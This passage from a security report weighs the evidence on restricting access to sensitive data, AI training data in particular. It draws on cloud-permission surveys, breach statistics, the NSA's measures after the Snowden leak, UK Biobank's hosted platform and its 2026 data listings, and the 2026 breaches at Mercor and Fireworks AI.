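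Trials of access restriction are difficult partly because thefts are rare. Suppose that thieves take data through 0.5% of accounts each year and that restriction would halve this rate. A trial would need about 9,400 accounts in each group for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Most AI developers employ fewer people than that, and a company with enough thefts for such a trial would be unlikely to leave half of its accounts unrestricted until the study ended.

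Snooping is probably common enough to study. A developer that already planned to introduce just-in-time access could start with randomly chosen teams and compare how often reviewers in each group opened conversations they had no reason to read. It could also record how long people waited for approval, since the drawbacks of restricting access are as poorly measured as the benefits. Both groups would need equally thorough monitoring, because otherwise the one with better logs would appear to have more misuse.

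An experiment on theft could use a red team in place of real thieves, as the decoy experiment used penetration testers. Each tester would start with one employee's login on a copy of the company's systems, with either the old permissions or the reduced ones, and try to reach a marked dataset. The testers would also find the stored passwords and editable jobs that a list of permissions leaves out. Using AI agents as testers would be cheaper, because a developer can run the same agent a thousand times under each set of permissions, but the results would apply more directly to agents than to people.

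## Measurements and surveys of permissions in use

Cutting access can only help if organisations have granted more than people and programs need. Security companies measure this by scanning their customers' cloud accounts, where many developers keep training data. Nearly all the scans find far more access than anyone uses. But these companies sell products for removing the excess, so they benefit from alarming results. Academic researchers can rarely examine thousands of companies' cloud accounts to check the findings.

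Their customers may also be unusual. A company that buys a security product may be more careful than most, or it may have bought the product because it was in trouble.

### Permissions that nobody uses

Microsoft's *2023 State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report* gives the best-known figure, that identities (people and programs) used 1% of the permissions they held. It drew on more than 500 risk assessments of organisations using the Amazon, Microsoft and Google clouds. Microsoft's *2024 State of Multicloud Security Report* put the share at 2%, using 2023 data from customers whose clouds contained 209 million identities. Microsoft's *2021 State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report* covered about 150 organisations and found that more than 90% of identities used less than 5% of their permissions.

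Broad grants and inactive identities help explain why only 1% of granted permissions were used. More than half of the identities in the 2023 assessments were "super admins", which hold every permission on every resource. The clouds offered over 40,000 kinds of permission, and no job requires more than a small fraction of them. An administrator who holds 10,000 permissions and regularly uses 100 is using only 1%, even if she has a full workload. More than 60% of identities had done nothing for 90 days. If the 1% is an average across all identities, the active ones used about 2.5%.

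For training data, the bigger problem is that Microsoft counted permissions rather than the data they give access to. If a rater's only permission is to read a dataset of 40 million conversations, she has used 100% of her permissions once she opens one conversation. By this measure she would have no excess permissions, although she can read 39,999,999 conversations she hasn't opened. Conversely, many unused permissions are for things like starting virtual machines, and removing those does little to protect a dataset.

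Some unused permissions are still necessary. An engineer who restores backups may need permission to do so only once every two years, but she will need it urgently. Just-in-time access suits her better than no access.

Tenable's *Cloud and AI Security Risk Report 2026* (2026) has a more useful figure because it focuses on the most powerful identities. Tenable, a security company, scanned its customers' clouds between April and October 2025 and found that, on average, 49% of the identities that were administrators, or could make themselves administrators, had not been used for 90 days. These unused identities can reach almost everything, and removing them would affect hardly anyone, so they are probably the best place to start cutting access.

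Tenable's *The Cloud and AI Velocity Trap* (2026) reports that 52% of non-human identities, such as programs, had critical excess permissions, compared with 37% of human ones. Among the roles that companies had created for AI work, 73% of those for SageMaker, Amazon's service for building models, were idle, as were 70% of those for agents on Bedrock, its service for running and customising models. At 53% of organisations, outside accounts such as suppliers' could take on roles with critical excess permissions, and at 14% they could reach more than three-quarters of the organisation's cloud resources. A developer should check what an account can reach before giving it to a labelling company.

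### Keys that never expire

An access key is a long password that a program uses to log in to a cloud service. Unlike a temporary credential, it works until somebody revokes it. Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2026), updated in November, examined the keys of thousands of organisations that use the company's monitoring products. Among AWS user accounts with a working key, the share with one over three years old rose from 20% in 2023 to 30% in 2026. The share rose from about 17% to 29% for Google Cloud service accounts over the same period. For applications registered with Entra, Microsoft's identity service, it fell from a peak of about 17% in 2024 to 13%.

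Many old access keys are unused. An earlier edition of Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* found that 60% of AWS user accounts had a key more than a year old, and over half of those accounts had credentials unused for more than 90 days.

Tenable's scans show the opposite trend, with the share of organisations that have unused or old keys for over-powerful identities falling from 84% in 2024 to 65%. The two trends could both be real, because Tenable counts organisations with at least one such key, whereas Datadog counts only accounts that still have a working key. When a careful company gives up permanent keys altogether, its accounts drop out of Datadog's sample, and neglected accounts make up more of what remains. This may explain part of the rise in Datadog's figures. Datadog's login data fits this explanation, since 63% of organisations now use only single sign-on for the AWS console,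 up from 55% in 2024.

AI services are a new source of permanent keys. Datadog found them at nearly half of the organisations using Google's Gemini and 17% of those using Bedrock. Microsoft's AI service creates them automatically, and 97% of organisations leave them switched on. A thief would mainly use these keys to run models at the owner's expense, so they are less of a risk to training data than storage keys are.

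A data perimeter makes a stolen storage key less useful by rejecting requests from untrusted accounts or networks, even when the key is valid. Datadog reports that 55% of organisations on AWS have a data perimeter, up from 40% in 2025. This count is generous because a single policy with a suitable condition is enough to qualify. Most of these organisations protect individual storage folders, and only 2.3% use the main organisation-wide method. A company could therefore be among the 55% even if its perimeter doesn't cover its training data.

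Organisations are also slow to fix weak passwords and excess permissions. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* found that in the cloud accounts of companies' suppliers, it took almost eight months to fix half of these problems, compared with about a month for missing or faulty multifactor login. Correct multifactor login is well understood, but deciding whether a permission is excessive requires understanding the job it is for. Verizon's analysts consider this almost impossible under ordinary time pressure because cloud providers divide permissions so finely.

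### Training buckets and notebooks

Most scans cover cloud accounts in general, but Tenable (2025) looked at storage for training data. It found that 14% of organisations using Bedrock had at least one training bucket, or storage folder, without an explicit block on public access. It rated at least one bucket as overly permissive at 5% of organisations.

Not all of the 14% are exposing their data, because a bucket without the block is public only if another setting makes it so. The block prevents exposure if someone later changes that setting by mistake. The 5% is closer to a count of real problems, though "overly permissive" can also mean that too many people inside the company have access.

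Engineers often work with training data in notebooks, which are web pages where they write and run code. Tenable's *Cloud AI Risk Report 2025* found that 91% of organisations that had set up Amazon SageMaker had at least one notebook with root access, meaning full control of the machine it runs on. Amazon turns root access on by default. Of the organisations with notebooks on Vertex AI, Google's equivalent, 77% had at least one that ran under a default service account with too many permissions.

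The lower figure is probably more worrying. Root access gives an intruder the notebook's machine and its files, but an over-powerful service account can also give them data stored elsewhere, because any code in the notebook can use the account's permissions.

Both figures count organisations with at least one notebook that has a risky setting, which makes large organisations look worse. If each notebook independently had a 5% chance of a risky setting, 92% of organisations with 50 notebooks would have at least one. The same arithmetic makes access by many accounts dangerous, so the measure has some meaning, but it doesn't show whether risky notebooks are common or rare.

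### Secrets in public code

Wiz, another security company, studied AI developers themselves for its *Exposure Report*. Researchers started with the Forbes AI 50, a list of prominent private AI companies, and left out the few with no presence on GitHub, the main website for sharing code. They found working passwords, keys or similar secrets from 65% of the rest, roughly 30 companies. The researchers were Shay Berkovich and Rami McCarthy, according to SecureWorld's *Two-Thirds of Leading AI Companies Leaking Secrets on GitHub, Report Finds* (2025).

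The researchers searched much more thoroughly than an ordinary scanner does, reading old versions of files, deleted copies of projects and the logs of automated jobs. They also identified companies' employees, partly from followers and contributions, and searched their personal projects. One company with no public code of its own and only 14 members on the site had still leaked a secret, while they found no leaks from another with 60 public projects and 28 members.

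Wiz's study is the most relevant of these measurements because its sample comes from a published list of AI companies rather than from Wiz's customers. Some of the leaked keys gave access to training data, but the 65% figure covers every kind of secret, including keys to services such as voice generation. Wiz doesn't report how many of the companies had training data within reach of a leaked key, or whether anyone else found the keys first. Almost half of the researchers' warnings didn't reach the company or got no reply, so some keys may have kept working for a while.

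Microsoft found exposed secrets in 23% of the code repositories it analysed in 2023. Wiz's figure of 65% is a share of companies, so the two aren't comparable.

### What breach tallies count

Scans measure opportunities for theft and misuse. The largest public tally of actual cases is Verizon's, which combines records from almost a hundred contributors, including forensic firms, police forces and insurers. The 2026 edition covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches between November 2024 and October 2025.

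Verizon classes 766 of these, about 3.4% of the total, as privilege misuse, its nearest category to access abuse. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report Executive Summary* (2026) gives shares of 7% in the 2025 edition and 8% in the 2024 edition. The 2026 edition has more breaches than any before it, so the share could have fallen simply because outsiders broke in more often, and the decline doesn't necessarily mean that employees are behaving better. Verizon also attributes some of the change to which organisations contribute data and how well they detect malicious insiders.

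People inside the organisation were involved in 12% of breaches, including honest mistakes such as sending a file to the wrong address. Even in the misuse category, the most common motive was convenience (60%), followed by money (33%), then espionage and grudges (about 4% each). In a typical convenience case, an employee emails company data to her personal account so she can work from home.

Misuse is almost certainly undercounted, because a rater who reads her neighbour's conversations leaves a normal-looking log, while a ransomware attack is obvious to the company it hits. Verizon says many cases were found only because an employer reviewed the activity of someone who was leaving. Presumably others stayed hidden because the person didn't leave or nobody looked. The 3.4% is best read as a share of the breaches that people discover and report, and it doesn't give the chance that a given employee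 will misuse data.

### IBM's 92% and the missing comparison

IBM, which sells data-security products, sponsors a yearly study of breach costs by the Ponemon Institute, a research firm. In IBM's *2025 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2025), 97% of organisations that had suffered an AI-related security incident said they lacked proper AI access controls, a figure that has been widely repeated. The figure is 92% in IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026), which presents the latest edition. *IBM finds 92% of companies hit by AI security breaches* (Joos, 2026) reported that the affected company lacked access controls in nearly every incident. It is natural to conclude that controls would have prevented most of the breaches.

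These percentages come from fairly small groups. American Banker's *How AI is changing the cost of a data breach* reports that only 13% of the 600 organisations in the 2025 study, or 78, had an AI-related breach. In 2026, about one in five of 602 did, or roughly 120. So around two affected organisations had proper controls in the first study and ten in the second, and the drop from 97% to 92% in the share without them may be chance.

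The more serious problem is that the 92% describes only organisations that had an AI-related breach. It means little without the corresponding figure for those that didn't. Here is an invented example with 1,000 organisations:

| | AI-related breach | No AI-related breach | Share breached |
|---|---|---|---|
| No proper controls | 92 | 828 | 10% |
| Proper controls | 8 | 72 | 10% |

If 92% of 100 breached organisations and 92% of 900 unbreached ones lacked proper controls, the breach rate would be 10% with or without controls, so controls would make no difference. If only 450 of the 900 unbreached organisations lacked them, 17% of the organisations without controls would have had a breach, compared with 1.7% of those with controls, and controls would look very valuable. In both cases, a survey of only the breached organisations would report that 92% lacked proper controls.

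IBM's 2026 study provides part of the missing comparison. It reports that only 40% of organisations used access controls on AI models and data. If this refers to all 602 organisations, about 240 had controls and 360 did not. Ten of the 240 (4%) had an AI-related breach, compared with 110 of the 360 (about 30%). This appears to be quite strong evidence for controls.

It assumes, however, that the two percentages measure the same thing. The 92% lacked "proper" controls, and the 40% reported "using" controls, so an organisation with weak controls could belong to both groups. If half of the 110 had controls they considered inadequate, the apparent benefit would reverse, with AI-related breaches at 65 of the 240 organisations with controls (27%) and 55 of the 360 without (15%).

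Hindsight makes this kind of overlap likely. A security manager whose company has just had an AI-related breach is unlikely to describe its controls as proper, though a manager with identical controls and no such breach might. Companies that control access well probably also do other things well, such as installing updates, which could account for some of the difference. The study also covered only organisations that had suffered a breach of some kind, so it left out any whose controls had kept everyone out. TechCentral.ie's *As data breaches grow costlier, ungoverned AI creates new risks* (2026) describes the sample as 602 organisations in 17 industries and 16 countries, breached between March 2025 and February 2026.

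A fairer study would ask breached and unbreached organisations the same specific question about an earlier date, such as whether, a year ago, a second person had to approve access to sensitive data. It would also need to treat training data separately. The AI-related breaches that IBM counts are attacks on models or applications. Some reveal training data. In model inversion, for example, an attacker reconstructs the data from a model's answers, but limiting who can open the original files would not stop that.

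### Asking employees

Questionnaires can pick up incidents that breach tallies miss. Shikonde and Wa Nkongolo (2025), in *A Proactive Insider Threat Management Framework Using Explainable Machine Learning*, surveyed staff at three large organisations that handle sensitive data. Breaches of the rules on sharing information were the most common insider problem, at 61.7%, followed by unauthorised access at 46.7%. Both figures are much higher than Verizon's 3.4%, but they aren't directly comparable with it, because a staff survey can count the same incident once for every employee who remembers it. The survey suggests that improper access is familiar to many employees, at least in those three organisations.

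Researchers have also used questionnaires to study whether monitoring deters people. Kuo, Talley and Cheng (2019), in *Deterrence approach on the compliance with electronic medical records privacy policy*, analysed answers from 303 staff at a large Taiwanese medical centre. Staff who thought punishment for breaking the privacy rules was more certain or more severe also expressed a stronger intention to follow them. The link between certainty of punishment and intention varied with how closely staff thought the hospital monitored them.

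This is weak evidence about behaviour. One statement about electronic medical records (EMR) that staff rated was "I intend to continue complying with EMR privacy policy in the future". An employee who snoops every week has good reason to agree, even on an anonymous form. The researchers gave questionnaires only to departments willing to take part, which may have been the more conscientious ones. They also didn't test whether monitoring by itself was associated with better intentions, only whether it changed the effect of expected punishment. The hospital trial of warning emails is much better evidence because it recorded which files people opened.

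Kuo and colleagues also cite research in which monitoring lowered employees' trust in their employer and worsened their attitudes to work. They recommend monitoring employees no more than regulations require. A developer that records every file its engineers open may therefore damage their trust and morale.

### From excess access to harm

In all the scans, far more access was granted than used. This fits with IBM's survey, in which most organisations reported no access controls on their AI models and data. The percentages depend heavily on what each company counts, but the pattern holds across different clouds, years and competing firms' products. AI developers are probably not an exception, since so many people find their data useful.

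It is much less clear how much harm the excess permissions cause. The closest measurements are of attack paths, the chains of permissions and weaknesses that lead from an ordinary account to something valuable. In data that Verizon analysed, 16% of organisations were ones where an intruder with a low-level account had at least an 80% chance of taking over a key administrator account or system. Microsoft found an average of 351 attack paths per organisation, but a minority of organisations accounted for much of that average, as 42% had none and 7% had more than 1,000. These figures describe what an intruder could do after getting in. They don't measure how often intruders get in or use these paths.

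The tallies, conversely, count breaches but generally don't record whether the account involved needed the access it had. This matters because cutting excess access prevents only the harm done with that excess. An employee who emails a spreadsheet home to finish it that evening most likely needed it for her job. If most misuse is like that, a company could remove every unused permission and see little change in its misuse figures, and egress controls would help more. But if thieves mostly get in through forgotten administrator accounts, removing those accounts would help a great deal.

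A developer could find out which is closer to the truth by recording in every incident report when the account had last opened that dataset for legitimate work and whether the account's owner had a current task that required it.

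## What happened when organisations cut access

Scans show how much access an organisation could remove, but not what happens afterwards. The US National Security Agency (NSA) and UK Biobank, a charity that holds medical data for research, both narrowed access, and reviewers later examined the results in detail. A before-and-after comparison is weaker evidence than a randomised trial because other things usually change at the same time. The reviewers also mostly counted people, copies and finished tasks, and didn't compare the number of thefts before and after.

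### The NSA's cuts after 2013

Between August 2012 and May 2013, Edward Snowden, a contractor working as a system administrator for the NSA in Hawaii, copied about 1.5 million classified and sensitive documents. System administrators keep computers running, so they can often open files they have no reason to read. An AI developer's storage engineers have much the same access.

In August 2013 the NSA's director, Keith Alexander, said the agency was reducing its number of system administrators "by about 90 percent", according to a news report copied in Equipo Nizkor's *NSA to cut system administrators by 90 percent to limit data access* (2013). He had also announced a two-person rule, which let an administrator open or move key information only with a colleague present. The agency had some 15,000 sites to change, according to a report quoted in Schneier's *NSA Implements Two-Man Control for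 Sysadmins*.

The NSA changed other things too. Infosecurity Magazine's *NSA to Lay Off 90% of IT System Admins* reports that the agency had planned before the leaks to automate much of the administrators' work and was now doing so faster. The Washington Times (2013) reported that the agency was also moving to a cloud system in which machines would transfer and store sensitive data, and that the job cuts would come over several years. If thefts had stopped afterwards, it would have been hard to tell which change was responsible.

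After the leaks, the NSA drew up 40 security measures, and in June 2015 it told Congress that 34 were complete. The inspector general of the US Department of Defense checked this work in *NSA Should Take Additional Steps in Its Privileged Access-Related Secure-the-Net Initiatives* (2016). Auditors visited four sites and chose seven of the 40 measures, all concerning privileged access, which is more access than ordinary work on a system requires.

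| Measure | What the auditors found |
|---|---|
| Divide administrators into tiers with different powers | Done |
| Count administrators and remove access they don't need | Done |
| Require two people in data centres | Partly done |
| Require two-stage login for administrators | Partly done, with some high-risk users left out |
| Monitor privileged users with software | Not done effectively |
| Reduce the number of privileged users | Not done, and the number rose |
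| Reduce the number of people who may move data on removable media | Not done, and the number rose |

At three of the four sites, the auditors found unlocked server racks inside the data centres and too little oversight of people and equipment in the rooms. Two people who enter a room together can do little to check each other if they then work at opposite ends of it.

FCW's *Watchdog* (2017) says that the NSA reduced the number of its system administrators. This can be true even though the number of privileged users rose, because administrators are only some of those users. Censors removed the figures from the public version of the audit, so it doesn't show whether the reduction was close to 90%.

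### Counting before cutting

The NSA's attempt to reduce its number of privileged users went wrong at the start, because the agency didn't know how many it had. Officials had kept the list by hand in a spreadsheet, which they no longer had when the auditors asked for it. In the summer of 2013 the agency took privileged access away from only some of these users and made them apply by email to get it back. One NSA official said they were chosen arbitrarily. The DoD Office of Inspector General found that the number of privileged users then rose steadily.

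The list of people allowed to move data on removable media, such as memory sticks, had become corrupted in the months before the leaks. In January 2014 the agency made everyone apply again. Officials compared the number of applications with an earlier estimate, which they admitted they couldn't support, and recorded the difference as a reduction. The number of approved people then grew throughout the following year.

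For example, suppose 1,000 people have privileged access but officials believe the number is 1,500. Everyone reapplies, and 1,100 end up with access. The agency reports a 27% cut, although access has grown by 10%.

An AI developer that wants to narrow access to its training data should therefore first record which people and programs can reach each dataset, then count them the same way afterwards. Making everyone reapply is still a good idea because it produces a reliable list and forces people to state what they need, but it removes access only once. The auditors recommended that approvers follow a consistent process based on what the mission requires, and that the agency regularly compare how many privileged users it has with how many it needs.

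Some of the growth may have been justified. In its reply, the NSA said that its needs changed daily and that policy had shifted from "need to know" towards "need to share", with a common computer system for the intelligence agencies. It also said its layers of protection had significantly reduced the risk. The auditors agreed that some risks had fallen, but concluded that the measures had not fully achieved their purpose. Both based their judgements on the controls in place, and the audit doesn't measure whether fewer documents left the agency.

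### UK Biobank's move to a hosted platform

UK Biobank recruited 500,000 volunteers between 2006 and 2010 and shares their data with accredited researchers around the world, according to a minister's statement to Parliament (Hansard, 2026). It resembles a training-data store more than the NSA does. Its users mostly look for patterns across many records, rarely need to identify anyone, and work for thousands of other organisations.

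From 2012, UK Biobank removed names and other direct identifiers from its data and let researchers download copies to their own computers. Their institutions signed a contract to keep the data secure, not to share it, and to delete it at the end of the project, which could last up to three years. By mid-2024, more than 4,000 projects had received copies, according to the oversight committee's report (UK Biobank, 2026).

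Genome sequences were too large to send out in this way, so in 2021 the charity opened a hosted platform where researchers could analyse them without taking them away. In mid-2024 it made the platform the default for nearly all its data. By the end of August, its supplier had marked the data files in thousands of existing workspaces as non-downloadable.

The platform blocked downloads only of files that UK Biobank had supplied. Researchers have to take away their results, which journals require for publication, so they could still download files they had made themselves. Nobody checked those files before download. A researcher could copy a table of participants into a new file, alter it slightly and download it as if it were a research result. In practice, anyone with permission to read the data could also copy it, as in Lampson's access matrix.

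The contract and compulsory training prohibited this. *Annex 4 UK Biobank* (2026), by the campaign group medConfidential, pointed out the apparent lack of checks a month before the first known sale listing. UK Biobank had itself agreed with the government and the health service in 2025 to keep family doctors' records off the platform until it had checks in place, and it was already buying a system to provide them.

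### The listings of April 2026

On 14 April 2026, an anonymous researcher emailed UK Biobank to say that someone was selling its data on Xianyu, a Chinese consumer marketplace owned by Alibaba. Staff found more than 160 listings that mentioned UK Biobank or seemed related to it. Most offered summaries that were already public or help with analysis. Three appeared to offer participants' records, and one of these advertised data on all 500,000 people. Alibaba removed the listings, and UK Biobank believes that nobody bought the data.

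Early coverage, such as The Next Web's, described institutions downloading data they had legitimate access to and putting it up for sale. UK Biobank believes that in all three cases people altered data on the new platform and then exported it, rather than using the old downloads.

In two of the cases, the hospitals said the seller wasn't registered on the project and had used a registered colleague's account. One seller was a postgraduate researcher and the other a temporary employee. The third case was still unexplained when the committee reported in June, because a screenshot in the listing matched one hospital's project, but the dataset obtained from the seller by that hospital matched another hospital's project. UK Biobank relied heavily on the institutions' own accounts and had little opportunity to verify them.

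If those accounts are right, the listings are evidence about a half-finished restriction and provide little evidence about older copies. The platform had closed the easy way to take data out but left another open for about 20 months. Its supplier checked for unusual downloads only after they had happened. UK Biobank also searched the internet for exposed data but missed the listings. The committee's independent risk expert thought UK Biobank might never have found out about them without the email.

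Tracing the data worked much better. Analysts could match the participant codes in a screenshot to the project that had received them. An AI developer could give each labelling supplier different codes for the same conversations. Unlike canary tokens, these codes would work even if the thief never used anything in the stolen data. However, a careful thief could remove them, and UK Biobank couldn't conclusively match a sample from a later tip-off to any project.

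### Copies already released

Moving to the platform did not recover the data that researchers had already downloaded. About 3,000 projects still held copies in mid-2024, and UK Biobank let them keep those copies until their contracts ended. Around 1,200 of these projects were still running in April 2026. About 700 institutions had failed to confirm that they had deleted data from projects whose contracts had expired, and roughly 200 had exemptions from the download ban. UK Biobank has a contractual right to audit deletion, but it can't see who opens a file on a university's server or withdraw the file remotely.

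These copies also leak by accident. Journals often ask researchers to publish their code, and some researchers upload the data with it. According to The Next Web, an investigation in March 2026 found that UK Biobank data had leaked dozens of times through the code-sharing site GitHub. UK Biobank said in a statement that it now scans for such data every day and has suspended a major American university because one of the university's researchers was careless.

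The platform probably helps most in preventing accidental leaks, because a researcher without a local copy can't publish one by mistake. However, the committee's report doesn't compare the number of accidental leaks before and after the change. That comparison would be difficult because daily scans find leaks that nobody would have noticed in 2015.

An AI developer that has been sending files of conversations to labelling companies would have the same problem. It can stop sending new files immediately, but it has to persuade each company to delete the old ones and trust that it did. The developer can avoid most of this by showing raters the conversations on its own system from the beginning.

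### How output checks work

The missing control is an output check, also called an airlock. Files that a researcher wants to take away go to a holding area, where a person or a program examines them before releasing or refusing them. UK Biobank told potential suppliers that the aim is to let summaries out while keeping the data on individual participants secure. For example, a researcher can take away a table of average blood pressure by age group, but not a table with one row per participant.

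Small numbers are harder to judge. A table showing that one man in a village has a rare disease is technically a summary, but his neighbours may know who he is. In its guidance on published results, UK Biobank tells researchers to merge small categories, round figures and leave out very small counts. Totals can also reveal a hidden count. If a table hides one of three groups but gives the other two as 60 and 38 and the total as 100, anyone can work out that the hidden group has two people.

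UK Biobank estimated that checking files by hand would take more than 80 full-time staff, so it is buying an automated system. One part will hold the files, and another will use AI to decide which can leave, so that people have fewer to read. UK Biobank's *When will the UKB-RAP re-open?* says the charity is also adding controls on uploads from untrusted sources. This should make it harder to bring in software that disguises records as results.

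AI models are a problem for such checks. The oversight committee warned that someone might be able to prompt a model trained on participants' records into reproducing them. A model's weights file contains no rows of participants, so a checker that looks for rows would let it through. An AI developer could use an airlock for charts, error logs and samples of text, but the main product of a training-data store is a model, which is meant to leave the store. Reviewers also have to recognise what is valuable, and one trained to spot medical records could easily approve the release of a few hundred expert-written questions.

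### What the restriction cost researchers

Before the listings appeared, the Wellcome foundation gave £20 million to set up the platform, and UK Biobank had to train tens of thousands of researchers to use it. Researchers who study medical images objected that the platform lacked the tools they needed, so UK Biobank began granting exemptions.

The sudden closure probably harmed researchers more. On 23 April 2026, at the government's request, UK Biobank shut the platform and stopped all analyses running on it. It emailed 28,582 researchers that it expected to reopen in early May. Researchers replied that the closure threatened thesis deadlines, conference submissions and milestones in funded projects.

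The date for restoring access kept changing. In the notice *UKB-RAP*, the charity's chief executive, Collins (2026), promised a gradual reopening from September. Researchers would not be able to download any results at first, and a manual check with limited capacity would follow later in the year. He expected an automated system by early 2027. In mid-September, users were still asking below the notice when they would regain access.

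In October, Collins announced that an outside security company had confirmed that the platform met its security requirements. Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026), published on 13 November, reported that the charity was still waiting for approval from the government and health-data bodies. The University of Manchester's *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026), a notice for an event on 16 December, refers to a staged reopening. UK Biobank has extended every project by six months and said it would not charge for storage during the closure. These measures help a research group with a long grant more than a student whose funding runs out in the autumn.

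Complaints are a poor guide to these harms because researchers who had read the announcement had little reason to write in. Only 97 of nearly 1,300 support requests up to 7 May concerned the incident.

Much of the disruption came from adding the missing output check in a hurry, so hosted analysis was not to blame for all of it. If UK Biobank had waited until the check was ready before making the platform the default, researchers would have gone on downloading whole datasets for at least two more years. The partial restriction was probably still an improvement, but the charity should have treated the missing check as more urgent.

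Training, contracts, login security and searches for leaked data all changed during the same years, so it would be hard to isolate the platform's effect on misuse. The evidence on harm is limited but fairly reassuring. UK Biobank knows of no case since researchers gained access in 2012 in which someone identified a participant from its data without that participant's help. Of the about 425,000 participants the charity could contact, 158 had confirmed by 22 May that they were withdrawing because of the incident or the publicity around it. A buyer could still have identified someone without UK Biobank or the participant finding out.

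### When rules are too tight

Restrictions can also make work slower and more expensive. In *Protecting Against Leakers*, Schneier writes that requiring two people for a task can double its staff costs, and that employees whose needs keep changing work more slowly if they can open only what they need at the moment. He still considers limiting the number of people an organisation has to trust the best defence.

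When registration is slow, people with deadlines look for ways around it, and borrowing a colleague's login is one of the easiest. The report on UK Biobank doesn't explain how the two unregistered sellers came to use their colleagues' accounts, and slow registration is unlikely to be why they sold medical records. But where people routinely share accounts to save time, a thief using a colleague's account won't stand out. A developer can make sharing less tempting by making registration quick.

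An official override is safer than a borrowed login. Hospitals, for example, may let a doctor open a blocked record in an emergency if she gives a reason, and have someone review the access later. As with alerts, the review is useful only if harmless cases are fairly rare. If staff misuse the override ten times a month and use it 100 times in total, reviewers find misuse in one case in ten, but if the ordinary rules are so tight that staff use it 5,000 times, they find misuse in only one case in 500.

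AI developers face a similar trade-off if they limit each research team to its own project's data. For example, if all 400 staff at a company can open all ten of its datasets, there are 4,000 pairings of a person with a dataset they can read. Splitting the staff into ten teams of 40, each with one dataset, would reduce this to 400, and a thief with one stolen login would usually get one dataset instead of ten. If 20 engineers who maintain the pipeline still need all ten, the number rises to 580, and those 20 accounts become the obvious targets.

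Access boundaries hinder work that crosses them. An engineer investigating why a model apologises too much may need another team's conversations and not know they exist. Two teams could also pay experts to write nearly the same tasks. Just-in-time access can help the engineer if she can search a catalogue that describes each dataset without showing its contents. If engineers on one team keep requesting exceptions for the same dataset, the boundary is probably in the wrong place, and the company should move it before they start sharing passwords to get around it.

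## Breaches and accidental exposures of AI training data

The NSA and UK Biobank are not AI developers, but in 2026 intruders also got into several companies that store or process training data. Reports on these breaches describe how the intruders got in and what the companies noticed, and some show whether the account or program involved needed its access. Most of the details come from the companies' own descriptions of their failures, often written within weeks, so later findings may change them.

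### Mercor

Mercor supplies training data to Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and others. It holds material from these customers' projects and personal records about its contractors, such as identity documents and recorded interviews.

Besides staff, software that runs in Mercor's systems with stored passwords may be able to reach this data. Such software included LiteLLM, a free library that connects applications to AI services and is downloaded about 97 million times a month. In late March 2026, a hacking group called TeamPCP used a stolen login to publish two malicious versions of LiteLLM, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026). These versions sent the group passwords and keys from the computers that ran them. TeamPCP had obtained the login through an earlier attack on a security scanner, a program that finds weaknesses in software.

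The malicious versions of LiteLLM were available for about 40 minutes. Nolan (2026) reports in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* that Mercor confirmed a breach and said it had "moved promptly" to contain it. In that statement, Mercor did not say when it noticed the breach, or whether its own monitoring or a public warning about LiteLLM alerted it.

The extortion gang Lapsus$ later claimed to have Mercor's data. Much of what people have repeated about the theft comes from the gang or from lawsuits.

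| Statement | Basis |
|---|---|
| Mercor suffered a breach linked to LiteLLM and was "one of thousands of companies" affected | Confirmed by Mercor |
| The thieves took up to four terabytes, including source code and database records | Claimed by Lapsus$ |
| This included 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database and about three terabytes of interview videos and identity documents | Court filings and hackers' claims |
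| The breach may have exposed names and Social Security numbers of more than 40,000 people | Press reports and a lawsuit |
| Customers' datasets and details of their AI projects may have leaked | Unconfirmed reports |

Lapsus$ published samples that appeared to include internal messages and two videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. The samples make it likely that the gang had some of Mercor's data, but they don't establish how much. The Next Web presents the four-terabyte figure as Mercor's finding, while Nolan attributes it to Lapsus$, which had a reason to exaggerate because it was auctioning the data.

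The claimed total is almost entirely code, user records and video. Customers' training tasks may still have been exposed, because a complete set of questions and grading criteria could be too small to show up in a breakdown like this.

Meta suspended its work with Mercor indefinitely, while OpenAI investigated but continued its projects. According to The Next Web, the companies were worried that their methods, such as the rules for choosing and labelling data, would leak. Because Mercor works for several competing developers, one theft could have exposed the methods of all of them. Meta's suspension does not show that its methods had leaked.

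Contractors filed at least seven class-action lawsuits, according to OECD's *Mercor Faces Lawsuits After AI Training Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Worker Information*, an AI-generated summary of news coverage. The summary lists screenshots of contractors' computers among the exposed data. Software like the kind Katya had to install takes such screenshots to check that people are working. Monitoring can thus create more sensitive data for the company to protect.

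Mercor could probably have kept the malicious code out by waiting before it installed new versions of a library. Three days would have been more than enough, since the bad versions disappeared within 40 minutes, or within hours by Nolan's account, but such a wait would also delay urgent security fixes unless somebody made exceptions. Egress controls, which restrict outbound connections, could also have helped, because the code had to send the stolen keys to an unfamiliar address. If Lapsus$ really took four terabytes, which takes days to copy over a 100-megabit connection, an alarm for large transfers might also have worked in time. However, it is still unclear how Lapsus$ got the data, and these measures would have helped only if it used what TeamPCP stole.

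### Fireworks AI

Fireworks AI runs and tunes models for more than 10,000 customers. It held some customers' datasets and partly trained models, along with keys that customers had issued to give it access to their own cloud storage. An intruder could use those keys to reach data that Fireworks didn't store.

On 6 October 2026, Fireworks discovered that somebody was misusing its internal credentials. The intruder had read passwords and keys that customers had stored for evaluation jobs. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) notes that Fireworks hasn't said how the intruder got the credentials. On 24 October, an intruder reached the company's development machines through the cloud provider that hosted them. *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026) reports that Fireworks detected this second intrusion the same day.

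Same-day detection didn't prevent a theft at Fireworks AI. The company's second breach involved tens of thousands of files, some containing customers' data, according to an unnamed person quoted in Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026).

Fireworks' account of the first breach also became more serious. In its first notice, the company said it had no evidence that the intruder had accessed customers' models or training data. A month later, it said that the breach had affected datasets and unfinished models in a limited number of accounts. A company that reports no evidence of access in the first week of an investigation may simply not have finished reading the logs.

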